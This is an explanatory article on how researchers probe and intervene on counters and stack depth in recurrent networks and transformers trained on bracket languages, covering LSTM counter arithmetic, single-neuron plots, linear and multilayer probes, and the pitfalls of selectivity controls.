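# Probing and intervening on counters and stack depth in neural networks

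## What must a network remember to match brackets?

A string of brackets is balanced when every opening bracket has its own closing bracket of the same type later in the string. Sets of such strings are standard objects in formal language theory, the mathematical study of which strings a set of rules permits, and researchers have trained neural networks on languages of this kind since the 1990s. These languages are useful because their rules are completely known. At each position in a bracket string, a person can work out exactly what a reader would need to remember to continue correctly, then look for that quantity among the numbers inside the network, which isn't possible with ordinary text.

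The networks are either recurrent networks or transformers. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a fixed-size list of numbers that it updates at every step. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, can access all earlier positions directly. In both, the "hidden state" is the vector of numbers at one position and layer.

### Counters and stacks

The simplest bracket language is Dyck-1, the balanced strings with a single bracket type, such as `(())()`. Its one important quantity is the depth, which is the number of brackets still open:

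$$\text{depth} = (\text{opening brackets so far}) - (\text{closing brackets so far})$$

A string belongs to Dyck-1 if its depth never drops below zero and ends at zero. A single counter can check this. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) defines a counter as a device that can be raised by a fixed amount, lowered by a fixed amount, or compared with zero. A counter machine is a finite set of states plus one or more counters. It has no operation for checking whether a counter equals a nonzero value, such as seven.

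Weiss and colleagues describe an even simpler case, the language a^n b^n, in which a run of a's precedes an equally long run of b's. Their machine raises its counter on each a and lowers it on each b. It rejects the string if an a follows a b, and accepts if the counter is zero at the end. The count rises and then falls, whereas in Dyck-1 it can change direction any number of times. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, call counting of the Dyck-1 kind dynamic counting. In a^n b^n, the count equals the position in the string throughout the run of a's, so a network that only tracked position would look as if it were counting.

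Dyck-1 generalises to several bracket types in two ways. Shuffle-k freely interleaves k Dyck-1 strings, each over a different bracket type, so `([)]` is a legal Shuffle-2 string, and k separate counters suffice. Dyck-k also requires brackets to close in last-in-first-out order, which rules out `([)]`. When k is two or more, a machine that takes one step per symbol cannot recognise Dyck-k with counters alone, however many it has, because counters don't record order.

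Dyck-k requires a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end only. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives the procedure. Each opening bracket is added to the stack (a push). Each closing bracket removes the most recently added one (a pop), and the two must be of the same type. Depth is the height of the stack, and the stack top is the most recent bracket still open.

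In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) defined Dyck-(k,m), the Dyck-k strings that never nest more than m deep. Every context-free language (roughly, every language with nested grammar) can be built from some Dyck-k, but they limited the depth because clauses in human languages rarely nest more than three deep.

### What the next symbol depends on

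Experimenters usually train these networks to predict what may come next. For the string `([()])`, the table gives the depth and stack top after each symbol, and the closing brackets that may legally follow. Opening brackets are always legal unless the string has reached a depth limit.

| Symbol read | Depth | Stack top | Open round, open square | Valid closers in Dyck-2 | Valid closers in Shuffle-2 |
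|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` | 1, 0 | `)` | `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `[` | 1, 1 | `]` | `)` or `]` |
| `(` | 3 | `(` | 2, 1 | `)` | `)` or `]` |
| `)` | 2 | `[` | 1, 1 | `]` | `)` or `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | 1, 0 | `)` | `)` |
| `)` | 0 | none | 0, 0 | none | none |

When all the brackets are round, the string is a Dyck-1 string. A closing bracket is valid when depth is above zero, and the string may end when depth is zero, so the correct prediction depends only on whether depth is zero. The network must still track the exact depth to detect when it returns to zero. But the correct prediction is the same at depth 3 as at depth 2, so changing a stored 3 to a 2 should not change the output at that position. If the network uses the count, the effect appears later, when the network treats the string as closed one bracket too early.

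In Shuffle-2, the network needs a separate depth for each bracket type, because the total depth doesn't determine which closing brackets are valid. A total depth of 2 could mean two unclosed round brackets, two square ones or one of each, and the valid closing brackets differ in each case.

Even separate counts for each bracket type are not enough for Dyck-2. The prefixes `([` and `[(` both have depth 2, with one round and one square bracket open, but only `]` can close the last bracket of the first prefix and only `)` can close that of the second. Because the counts are identical, nothing computed from them can distinguish the two prefixes, whereas the top of the stack can.

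Leaving aside any depth limit, a network needs only the top of the stack to predict the next symbol, but it needs the rest of the stack for later predictions. In the fourth row of the table, a round bracket closes and the square bracket beneath it becomes the top again, so a recurrent network must have stored the square bracket in the meantime. Hewitt and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on memory. With k bracket types and m open brackets there are k^m possible stacks, each requiring a different sequence of closing brackets, so the memory has to grow in proportion to m log k. For Dyck-(20,10), that means about 10^13 full stacks, or 43 bits. Depth alone takes eleven values in the same language and fits in four bits, so finding it in a hidden state accounts for only a small part of what the network has to store.

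### Scoring the predictions

Suzgun and colleagues show the network only valid strings. At each step, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every symbol in the alphabet, and any symbol that scores above 0.5 counts as predicted. A prediction is correct only if it contains exactly the valid next symbols. Other experimenters train the network as an ordinary language model, which outputs a probability distribution over the next symbol.

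There are two common ways to add up the results, and they can give very different impressions of the same network. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, reports both:

$$A_{\text{pos}} = \frac{\text{positions with exactly the right set}}{\text{all positions}} \qquad A_{\text{seq}} = \frac{\text{strings with every position right}}{\text{all strings}}$$

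If errors were independent, a network with 99% accuracy per position would get about 61% of 50-symbol strings entirely right, and one with 95% would get about 8%. Real errors tend to cluster, since one miscount can cause errors at several later positions, so whole-string accuracy is usually higher than these estimates. Per-position accuracy can also make a network look better than it is. A network with no memory that allowed a closing bracket everywhere would be right at five of the eight positions in the Dyck-1 string `(())()()`. Its whole-string accuracy would be zero, because every balanced string ends at depth zero, where a closing bracket isn't allowed. Removing part of a network can therefore cause a large fall in whole-string accuracy but only a modest fall in per-position accuracy, so it helps to see both.

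Suzgun and colleagues used the whole-string measure to compare counting with keeping a stack. In two experiments, they trained LSTMs with four hidden units on strings from the same Dyck-2 grammar, marking the valid continuations by the Shuffle-2 rules in one and by the Dyck-2 rules in the other. On test strings of 52 to 100 symbols, longer than any in training, median accuracy over ten runs was 99.35% under the Shuffle-2 rules and 0.20% under the Dyck-2 rules. Even at the lengths seen in training, the Dyck-2 median was only 31.29%.

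This is good evidence that the two tasks differ in practice as well as in theory. It is weaker evidence about LSTMs in general, because four units is very few. For two bracket types, the smallest LSTM that Hewitt and colleagues construct needs 2m units to handle nesting up to depth m, so with four units it could handle a depth of only two. When they trained LSTMs of the sizes their theory suggests on Dyck-(k,m), the networks extrapolated well.

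### Where the information could sit

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) carries two vectors from step to step, a cell state and an output. The cell state works as a running total. Learned multipliers called gates can add to this total, subtract from it or wipe it. The total has no built-in limit, so a single number in the cell state can serve as a counter. The output is a squashed and filtered copy of the cell state, and the layer that makes the prediction receives only this copy. A count that is easy to read from the cell state might therefore be much harder to read from the output.

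The GRU (gated recurrent unit), a close relative of the LSTM, has just one state vector, whose entries stay between −1 and 1. Weiss and colleagues argue that these bounds prevent a GRU with finite numerical precision from counting indefinitely, though it can learn to count up to some limit found in its training data.

Transformers keep information in a residual stream at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the symbol's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Later layers read from this sum and add to it. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over the positions it may read from, and uses them to bring back a weighted mixture of what those positions hold.

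A transformer doesn't pass a counter from one symbol to the next. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) showed how it can manage without one. Each opening bracket contributes +1 and each closing bracket −1, and a head averages these values by attending equally to every symbol up to and including the current one. The average equals depth divided by length. For `([()])`, ignoring bracket type, the six averages are 1, 1, 1, 1/2, 1/5 and 0.

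The last value is zero and the others are not, which is all that Dyck-1 predictions require. But the first three values are the same although the depths are 1, 2 and 3. A transformer with only this ratio and no separate signal for position can't tell when a string has reached a depth limit, and Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that it fails on Dyck-1 with any limit above one. A network said to represent depth may therefore hold a quantity that can substitute for depth in one language but not in a closely related one.

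A transformer can find the top of the stack by looking back at earlier brackets, which a recurrent network cannot do. Yao and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer for Dyck-(k,m) that uses this method. Its first layer computes the depth at each position and stores it as a number in the residual stream. Its second layer uses those depths to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket. The attention pattern therefore identifies the stack top, and no single position needs to store the full stack. The construction proves that weights can implement this method, but training may well produce a different one.

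### Decodable, causally used, explained

The basic tool for finding such quantities is the probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen variable, such as depth, from a hidden state while the network stays fixed. If the probe succeeds, the variable is decodable. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the probe is trained separately from the network, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses that variable to make its own predictions. The network is bound to ignore some decodable variables. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that some units in their LSTMs counted the length of the input, a number that no rule of a bracket language requires.

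Testing whether a network uses depth requires an intervention, which means changing part of its internal state or wiring while it runs and observing the output. The network causally uses depth if changing the stored value changes its predictions in the way that a change of depth should. Deleting the value is a cruder test, and recent results from it are mixed. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, could decode depth from transformers trained on Dyck-(k,m). Removing that information from the residual stream hardly affected accuracy, but blocking attention to the stack top ruined it. Singh removed a single depth-related direction from the final hidden states of a transformer trained on Shuffle-6, and whole-string accuracy fell to nearly zero. These findings needn't conflict, because predictions in Shuffle-k depend on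 the separate depths, while in Dyck-k depth adds little once the network can find the stack top.

Even a clean demonstration that a network uses a representation does not identify a mechanism. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of a network's activations and the transformations on them that together produce a behaviour. They warn that an intervention can succeed by an unintended route, so its success is evidence of causal influence but not an explanation. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, similarly distinguish the data structures a network learns from the algorithms that update and read them, and describe their own probing results as findings about data structures.

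A mechanistic explanation of an LSTM trained on Dyck-1 would specify which parts of the network add one at an opening bracket, subtract one at a closing bracket, store the total between brackets, and compare it with zero. It would also yield testable predictions. For example, if we add one to the stored total halfway through a string, the network should then permit exactly one closing bracket too many.

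## Can a single neuron be seen counting?

In an LSTM, often yes, because the rule that updates the cell state is already an addition. For a single unit it is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

where $c_t$ is the unit's cell state after symbol t. The forget gate $f_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old value survives. The candidate $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1, and the input gate $i_t$, which also runs from 0 to 1, sets how much of the candidate gets in. The network computes all three afresh at every step from the current symbol and its own previous output.

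### The arithmetic of a counter

Weiss and colleagues worked out the settings that turn this rule into a counter. The rule becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} \pm 1$ when both gates are 1 and g is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. Setting the input gate to 0 while the forget gate stays at 1 keeps the count unchanged, which is useful for symbols that aren't brackets. Setting both gates to 0 resets it. These settings are all at the ends of their ranges, where the squashing functions behind the gates are almost flat, so training can hold a gate there without fine tuning.

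But a gate never quite reaches 1. The table compares a perfect counter with one whose forget gate stays at 0.95, both run on the string `(()(()))`.

| Symbol read | Cell state with f = 1 (equals depth) | tanh of that cell state | Cell state with f = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 0.762 | 1.00 |
| `(` | 2 | 0.964 | 1.95 |
| `)` | 1 | 0.762 | 0.85 |
| `(` | 2 | 0.964 | 1.81 |
| `(` | 3 | 0.995 | 2.72 |
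| `)` | 2 | 0.964 | 1.58 |
| `)` | 1 | 0.762 | 0.50 |
| `)` | 0 | 0 | −0.52 |

The leaky counter ends half a bracket too low. It loses a fixed fraction of the count at each step, so the error is largest for deep nesting. At a count of 20, a 5% leak removes 1, which cancels the next opening bracket and stops the count from rising further.

The output that reaches the prediction layer is $h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$, where $o_t$ is a third gate. Even with that gate fully open, large counts produce nearly equal outputs. Counts of 3 and 4 differ by 1 in the cell state, but their outputs are 0.995 and 0.999. This matters little for Dyck-1, which only requires distinguishing depth 0 from other depths, since depths 0 and 1 produce outputs of 0 and 0.762. Weiss and colleagues point out that comparing two counters through the tanh is unreliable.

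A network can distinguish large depths somewhat better by counting in smaller steps. If each bracket adds 0.25, depths 3 and 4 come out as 0.635 and 0.762, but depths 0 and 1 are then only 0.245 apart. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) describes a related trade-off in LSTMs trained on a^n b^n, where the output reached its limits too soon to carry the count. An output at its limit keeps the gates steady, and therefore the cell state accurate, but gives the classifier little information about the count.

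A GRU updates its single state vector by the rule

$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\,\tilde h_t$$

with the candidate $\tilde h_t$ between −1 and 1 and the gate $z_t$ between 0 and 1. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, which is what confines it to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a GRU counts in steps of 0.1. It runs out of room after ten opening brackets, and the steps get harder to make along the way. With the candidate at 1, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 takes $1 - z_t = 0.2$, while moving from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 0.5. The gate would have to vary with the count itself, and to take exact values in the middle of its range, where small errors matter. Smaller steps extend the range but demand more precision.

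An LSTM can count without limit in a single unit because it has separate gates for keeping the old value and adding to it, so it can do both fully at once. A GRU has to trade one against the other. Weiss and colleagues note that an LSTM variant that ties its two gates together, with $i_t = 1 - f_t$, can't count without limit in a single unit either. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020) analyses idealised networks whose gates are exactly at their limits. In these networks, the LSTM's usable memory grows with the logarithm of the input length, as storing a counter requires, while the GRU's stays constant.

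### Plots from 2015 to 2020

None of this guarantees that training finds such a counter. To check, an experimenter picks some strings, runs the trained network over them and records the cell state of every unit at every position. Each unit becomes a line on a chart, with the true depth drawn alongside. With ten units it is easy to look at all of them. With hundreds, it is quicker to compute for each unit j

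$$r_j = \operatorname{corr}(c_{t,j},\ \text{depth}_t)$$

over all positions, sort the units by the size of $r_j$, and plot the leaders. The sign doesn't matter, since a counter that runs downwards works just as well.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) inspected single cells by eye. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured the text according to the value of one cell at a time. One cell started high at each new line and fell slowly with every character until the next line break. Another rose with the code's indentation, a form of nesting depth. A third switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for about 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100.

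These pictures are suggestive but coarse. The colour scale showed tanh(c), so a cell that added 1 per level of indentation would have looked the same at level 4 as at level 5. Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was above 0.9, and described units as nearly perfect integrators when their forget gates were almost always above that threshold. The threshold is too low for exact counting, because a forget gate of 0.9 keeps only about 0.5% of a stored value after 50 symbols. Even a gate of 0.99 keeps only about 60%.

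A year later, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) made this inspection an interactive search with their tool *LSTMVis*. The user marks a stretch of text and sets a threshold. The tool lists the units that stay above the threshold throughout the stretch, then searches the data for other stretches where a similar set of units is on. They tried it on an LSTM with two layers of 300 units, using an artificial language of digits and brackets nested at most four deep, in which every digit had to equal the current depth. When they marked an opening bracket that reached level four, several units were active together, and the matches were other level-four stretches of varying length.

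Units that come on at level four detect one particular depth rather than count, and a handful of such detectors can track depth when there are only four levels. The digits also required the network to track the exact depth at each step, which Dyck-1 doesn't. Strobelt and colleagues write that the tool can't confirm or deny a hypothesis, only offer clues for further analysis, and that single interpretable units were rare in text and biological data, with quotes, brackets and commas among the few exceptions.

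Formal languages let researchers compare a unit's plotted values with a known count. In 2018 Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten units, on a^n b^n with n up to 100. They then plotted the LSTM's units on a string of a thousand a's followed by a thousand b's. The plot clearly showed counting, although the network misclassified the string. On a^n b^n c^n, where the b's and the c's must each match the a's in number, two of the LSTM's units acted as counters. The GRU plots showed no counting as clear as this. Some of its units may have counted over a limited range, but they became erratic towards the end of the long string.

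The two networks also differed in accuracy. The LSTM classified a^n b^n correctly up to n = 256, while the GRU began accepting strings with one b too many at n = 39, well inside its training range. On random test strings whose run lengths were off by at most a few symbols, the LSTM scored 100% on a^n b^n and 98.6% on a^n b^n c^n. The GRU scored about 87% on both.

In 2019, Suzgun and colleagues tested dynamic counting on Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k. On Dyck-1 strings longer than any in training, median whole-string accuracy was 100% for LSTMs, 84.38% for GRUs and 7.19% for simple recurrent networks without gates. On Shuffle-6 the figures were 98.14%, 85.14% and 0.15%.

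Their most convincing plot shows an eight-unit LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, in which six units each followed the depth of a different bracket type, step for step. It is hard to think of another quantity that would produce six separate zigzags, each matching its own bracket type, whereas a single smooth curve resembling depth could have several explanations. They also found that one unit is enough for Dyck-1 and two are enough for Shuffle-2.

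Suzgun and colleagues' plots helped much less when they had no curve to compare them with. A four-unit LSTM learned to supply the last closing bracket of a Dyck-2 string with perfect accuracy, but they could say only that its cell states looked like some complex form of counting.

Ranking units by their correlation with nesting depth extended the method to larger networks. In *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020) converted linguists' syntax trees for sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* into nested brackets. They trained one LSTM with 100 units on the brackets alone, another with 1,000 units on brackets mixed with words, and a third on programs in Lisp, a programming language full of parentheses. The best single unit in each network had a correlation with nesting depth of 0.9969, 0.9978 and 0.9995, respectively.

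Shibata and colleagues also found that the amount added to the count at each step, $i_t g_t$, clustered around −1, 0 and 1, as the counter arithmetic requires. This happened even in a network trained on plain sentences without brackets. In the brackets-only network, the best unit moved in steps of nearly 1 and finished every sentence at about −2. The zero point of a learned counter can therefore be any value, as long as the rest of the network treats that value as zero.

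In the network trained on brackets and words, the size of the same unit's output varied between 0 and 1 with no clear relation to depth. Once tanh(c) is close to 1 or −1, the size of the output is almost equal to the value of the output gate, which changes from word to word. The near-perfect correlation is therefore with the cell state, c, which the prediction layer never receives directly. The network still predicted the end of the sentence almost perfectly, but the plots don't show how it used the count.

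### Counters that drift

We can learn more from these networks' errors than from their successes. Weiss and colleagues found that beyond n = 256 their LSTM began to reject a^n b^n and accept a^n b^(n+1). They attribute this to gates that didn't quite reach their limits, so the unit might add 0.99 for each a but subtract only 0.98 for each b. At those rates, a hundred a's and a hundred b's leave the counter at 1 instead of 0, and the network accepts the string only after one more b. Their real LSTM was more accurate than that, but it failed in the same direction.

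El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, tested the Dyck-1 result on much longer strings. They trained ten one-unit LSTMs on strings of up to 50 symbols. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols the LSTMs were almost perfect, in line with what Suzgun and colleagues had found. On strings of 1,000 symbols none of them got any string entirely right, and their first mistake came on average around symbol 917. For one-unit GRUs it came around symbol 473. The earlier claim that LSTMs count without limit therefore needs qualifying, because the trained weights only approximate the rule that would allow it.

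El-Naggar and colleagues then tested networks on 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. Most of the LSTMs went wrong shortly before the end, as if the counter had reached zero too soon. A leaking forget gate would cause this, as in the table above. LSTMs also did better when the same number of symbols came in shallower waves, which fits a leak that grows with depth. El-Naggar and colleagues briefly checked the gates and found only a few networks in which any had reached their limits.

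This is better evidence than a high correlation on strings the network gets right, because the drift predicts which mistakes the network will make. The one-unit networks are also evidence, because they have nowhere else to store the depth. If one of them handles Dyck-1 strings of 100 symbols correctly, the count must be in its single unit.

That inference doesn't hold for larger networks, but a network's connections can sometimes provide evidence that the plot lacks. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks that an evolutionary search kept as small as possible. In the one for a^n b^n c^n, one unit counts up on the a's and down on the b's. Another counts up on both and down on the c's, and triggers the end-of-string prediction. For some related languages, the paper uses the connections to prove that the network accepts only strings of the language.

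Networks trained by gradient descent tend to end up near such solutions without reaching them. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) compares a hand-built three-unit LSTM with the best one that training produced. The hand-built network gives the right probabilities on a^n b^n for every n, but the trained one first fails at n = 73.

### What a matching line leaves open

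In most published examples, the experimenter picks the best-looking unit from a network with many, so some good matches will turn up by luck. If 1,000 units held pure noise and we compared each of them with depth at 20 independent positions, the best would typically reach a correlation of about 0.7. Over 5,000 positions the figure falls to about 0.05, so luck cannot explain a correlation of 0.997 across a whole corpus. Luck could explain a good match in a plot of one short string, especially because depth and cell states both change gradually, so neighbouring positions are far from independent. A simple precaution is to choose the unit on one set of strings and report its correlation on another.

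A unit's activation can correlate very highly with depth and still give the wrong count. If we estimate depth from the unit with a straight-line fit, the typical error is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation of depth. If that standard deviation is 5, the typical error at r = 0.9969 is about 0.4 of a bracket, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the wrong depth about one time in five, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. At r = 0.9995 the typical error is 0.16, and rounding almost always works. Bracket matching needs an exact count, so the share of positions where the rounded value is right would be more useful than the correlation.

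Depth also correlates with other quantities, such as position in the string, which the length-counting units of Suzgun and colleagues tracked. In Shuffle-2, if the two depths vary independently and with equal variance, a unit that counts only round brackets will correlate with total depth at 0.71 and could be mistaken for a rough counter of total depth. A unit whose activation stops rising at depth 3 is indistinguishable from a true counter on strings that never nest more than three deep.

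Testing the neuron on strings where the candidate quantities differ solves much of this problem. On `()()()()`, position climbs to 8 while depth alternates between 1 and 0, and a string nested deeper than any in training reveals a unit that stops counting too early. But these tests can only rule out alternatives that the experimenter has thought of.

The count may also be spread across several units, which is a harder problem. Suppose one unit holds half the depth plus some unrelated quantity, and another holds half the depth minus the same quantity. Their sum is the depth. If the unrelated quantity has twice the standard deviation of depth, each unit correlates with depth at only 0.24, and neither would stand out in a ranking of units by correlation.

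Trained networks do seem to spread counting across several units. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, noticed units that appeared to count together in a four-unit LSTM trained on a^n b^n c^n d^n. They also trained LSTMs with 36 units on a^n b^n, which needs only one. The extra units made training more stable but did not reliably extend the range of the count, which Suzgun et al. attributed to collaborative counting. When one such network was given a thousand a's followed by a thousand b's, the values of several units still rose and fell with the input, but the network predicted the end of the string three symbols too early.

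Shibata and colleagues found the same pattern when they labelled each bracket with its type of phrase. For verb phrases, the best single unit's activation rose with depth, but with a lot of scatter. A weighted sum over many units tracked depth far better, with correlations of 0.983 on labelled brackets alone and 0.995 when the words were included.

The absence of a counter neuron is weak evidence that a network isn't counting. The GRUs of Suzgun and colleagues had a median accuracy of 100% on Dyck-1 strings of the lengths seen in training, which is possible only if the state distinguishes one depth from another. Yet no unit was clearly a counter in the GRU plots of Weiss and colleagues, though these were for other languages. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes how researchers across the field looked for other units of explanation because what a network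 represents need not correspond to its individual neurons. LSTMs are a favourable case for single-neuron counters because their gates scale each unit of the cell state separately, giving each one its own memory.

A neuron that visibly follows the count may not be the one the network uses. Several units may carry the count, and the output may depend on only some of them, or on a combination. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) picked out two neurons in a 20-unit LSTM that visibly followed the count. When they copied both values into another run, the output matched the new count in only 40% of trials. In GRUs, however, they could move the count successfully along directions that combine many neurons.

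## How is nesting depth read from a hidden state with a probe?

A probe reads all the units together, so it can find a count that no single unit shows. But because the probe is trained, it can also learn to use quantities that correlate with depth, or to compute depth from other information in the hidden state. Much of the effort in a careful probing experiment goes into ruling out these possibilities.

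### From strings to a probe

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the network on its bracket language, then freeze its weights.
2. Run the network over a set of balanced strings. At every position, save the hidden state h and the true depth d, which a few lines of code can count from the string.
3. Divide the strings into a training set and a test set, keeping all the positions of a string on the same side.
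4. Fit the probe to the training pairs.
5. Compare the probe's predictions with the true depths in the test set.

Splitting the data by string keeps near-identical neighbouring positions from being divided between the training and test sets, but some overlap remains. When a network reads from left to right, its hidden state depends only on the symbols so far, so any two strings that begin `(()` produce the same vector at the third symbol. Dyck-1 has only six possible beginnings of four symbols and 252 of ten. Many early test positions will therefore have the same hidden states as training positions, and a probe can get them right by memorising. Scoring the probe only on beginnings that never occur in the training set avoids this problem.

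The commonest probe is a linear classifier, which treats each depth as a separate class:

$$f(h) = Wh + b, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{f(h)_d}}{\sum_c e^{f(h)_c}}$$

W has one row for each possible depth, and the probe predicts the depth with the highest score. The cross-entropy loss is small when the true depth d gets most of the probability. The probe can read depth from a network that uses a separate direction for each depth, or from a counter that runs along a single line. For such a counter, if some weighted sum of the units, x, equals the depth, the probe can give depth c the score $cx - c^2/2$, which is highest for the whole number nearest to x. The probe can't predict a depth that was missing from its training set, because it never learned a useful row for that depth.

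A ridge regressor predicts depth as a number. It chooses w and b to minimise

$$\sum (w \cdot h + b - d)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where the second term discourages large weights. This assumes that each extra bracket moves the hidden state by the same amount along one direction, as in an ideal LSTM counter. The assumption is restrictive, but a probe that satisfies it can extrapolate to depths it has never seen.

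The third option is a small multilayer probe, $W_2\,g(W_1 h)$, where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative values to zero. It works with very few assumptions about how the network stores depth. That flexibility also makes its success weaker evidence about the network, because the probe may be doing some of the computation.

Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the attention layer's outputs in a transformer trained on Shuffle-2 had a correlation of about 0.99 with depth divided by length, with different coordinates following different bracket types. A depth of 2 after four symbols and a depth of 10 after twenty both give a ratio of 1/2, so a probe has to multiply the ratio by the length to recover the depth. A linear probe can't multiply two parts of the hidden state together, but a multilayer probe can learn to do so approximately. The multilayer probe could then report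 the exact depth at every position even if the network computes only the ratio.

### Depth probes on LSTMs

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes of this kind, which they called diagnostic classifiers, on networks that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. They used the probes because plots alone did not explain what a GRU was encoding.

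The first probes for bracket depth recovered it poorly. In *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) trained LSTMs on Dyck-2 strings of 100 symbols, then trained a single-layer probe to estimate nesting depth from the output and cell state together. The estimate was off by an average of 7.04 brackets for an LSTM with two hidden units and 1.34 for one with fifty. They concluded that the network preserved depth only marginally, although the fifty-unit LSTM chose the wrong closing bracket only 0.38% of the time.

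The task may explain the mismatch. Sennhauser and Berwick's task specified that the next symbol was a closing bracket, so the network had to predict only its type. The top of the stack determines that type, and the network never had to predict whether the string could end. The stack it had to store implies a depth, but perhaps not in a form that one layer can read.

In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020), Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal probed for nesting depth in LSTMs that had learned to predict every valid next symbol in Dyck-2. Their probe had one hidden layer of 32 units and read only the cell state. It reached 100% accuracy on unseen strings, where a string counted as correct only if the probe got the depth right at every step.

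So depth can be fully decoded from an LSTM trained on Dyck-2. We can't tell whether the task, the strings or the probe caused the different results, because the two experiments differ in all three.

### One probe for each counter

Tiwari and colleagues applied the method to transformers in 2025. They trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads to predict the next symbol in strings of 2 to 50 symbols from Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. They described each counter as the height of its own stack and trained one probe per stack to predict that height at every symbol. For the Shuffle-2 string `([)]`, the targets are 1, 1, 0, 0 for the round brackets and 0, 1, 1, 0 for the square ones. They concluded from the probes' success that the networks learn stack-like representations.

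The term "stack-like" is stronger than the experiment justifies. Each of these stacks contains only one type of bracket, so its height describes it completely. A probe that recovers the height has recovered only a count, which doesn't show that the network stores brackets in order.

Tiwari and colleagues also tested their method on a transformer whose algorithm they knew. They built it with Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights. The weights come from the program rather than from training, so the researchers know which quantities the network computes. If a probe can't find one of these quantities, the probing method is at fault.

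This is a useful test for missed detections but a weak one for false alarms. To test for false alarms, we would want a compiled network that handles brackets without computing depth, to see whether the probe can decode depth anyway. A compiled network is also an easy case, because Tracr gives the program's variables separate coordinates, while a trained network may mix them.

### What the selectivity figures measure

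The main safeguard against overpowered probes is the control task, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced for probes of ordinary language. Its probes predicted parts of speech from the hidden states of the language model ELMo. For the control, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. They drew these labels from the real distribution, so nouns, for example, remained as common as before. A probe can learn the control labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

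Their linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it was much better at memorising random labels. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

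Singh tabulates four selectivities of linear probes on the bracket transformers, each for one stack, and credits them to Tiwari and colleagues. The third column of the table below gives the highest score the control probe could have had, which is 100% minus the selectivity, because the real probe can't score above 100%. The last column is a rough illustration, explained below the table.

| Language | Selectivity | Most the control can have scored | Always guessing the commonest depth |
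|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 48.8% | 51.2% | 14% |
| Shuffle-2 | 68.7% | 31.3% | 28% |
| Shuffle-4 | 83.6% | 16.4% | 50% |
| Shuffle-6 | 85.8% | 14.2% | 62% |

Singh takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden state encodes depth. That would mean a network with six counters encodes one of them far better than a single-counter network encodes its own. This would be surprising, and the design of the control suggests a more ordinary explanation.

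As Singh describes it, the experimenter randomly perturbs the depth labels in the training set, trains the control probe on them, and then scores it against the true depths. Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control, the random labels follow no rule that a probe could memorise, and memorising them wouldn't help anyway, because the score depends on the true labels. The control probe's accuracy therefore stays near the guessing rate and shows hardly anything about how powerful the probe is.

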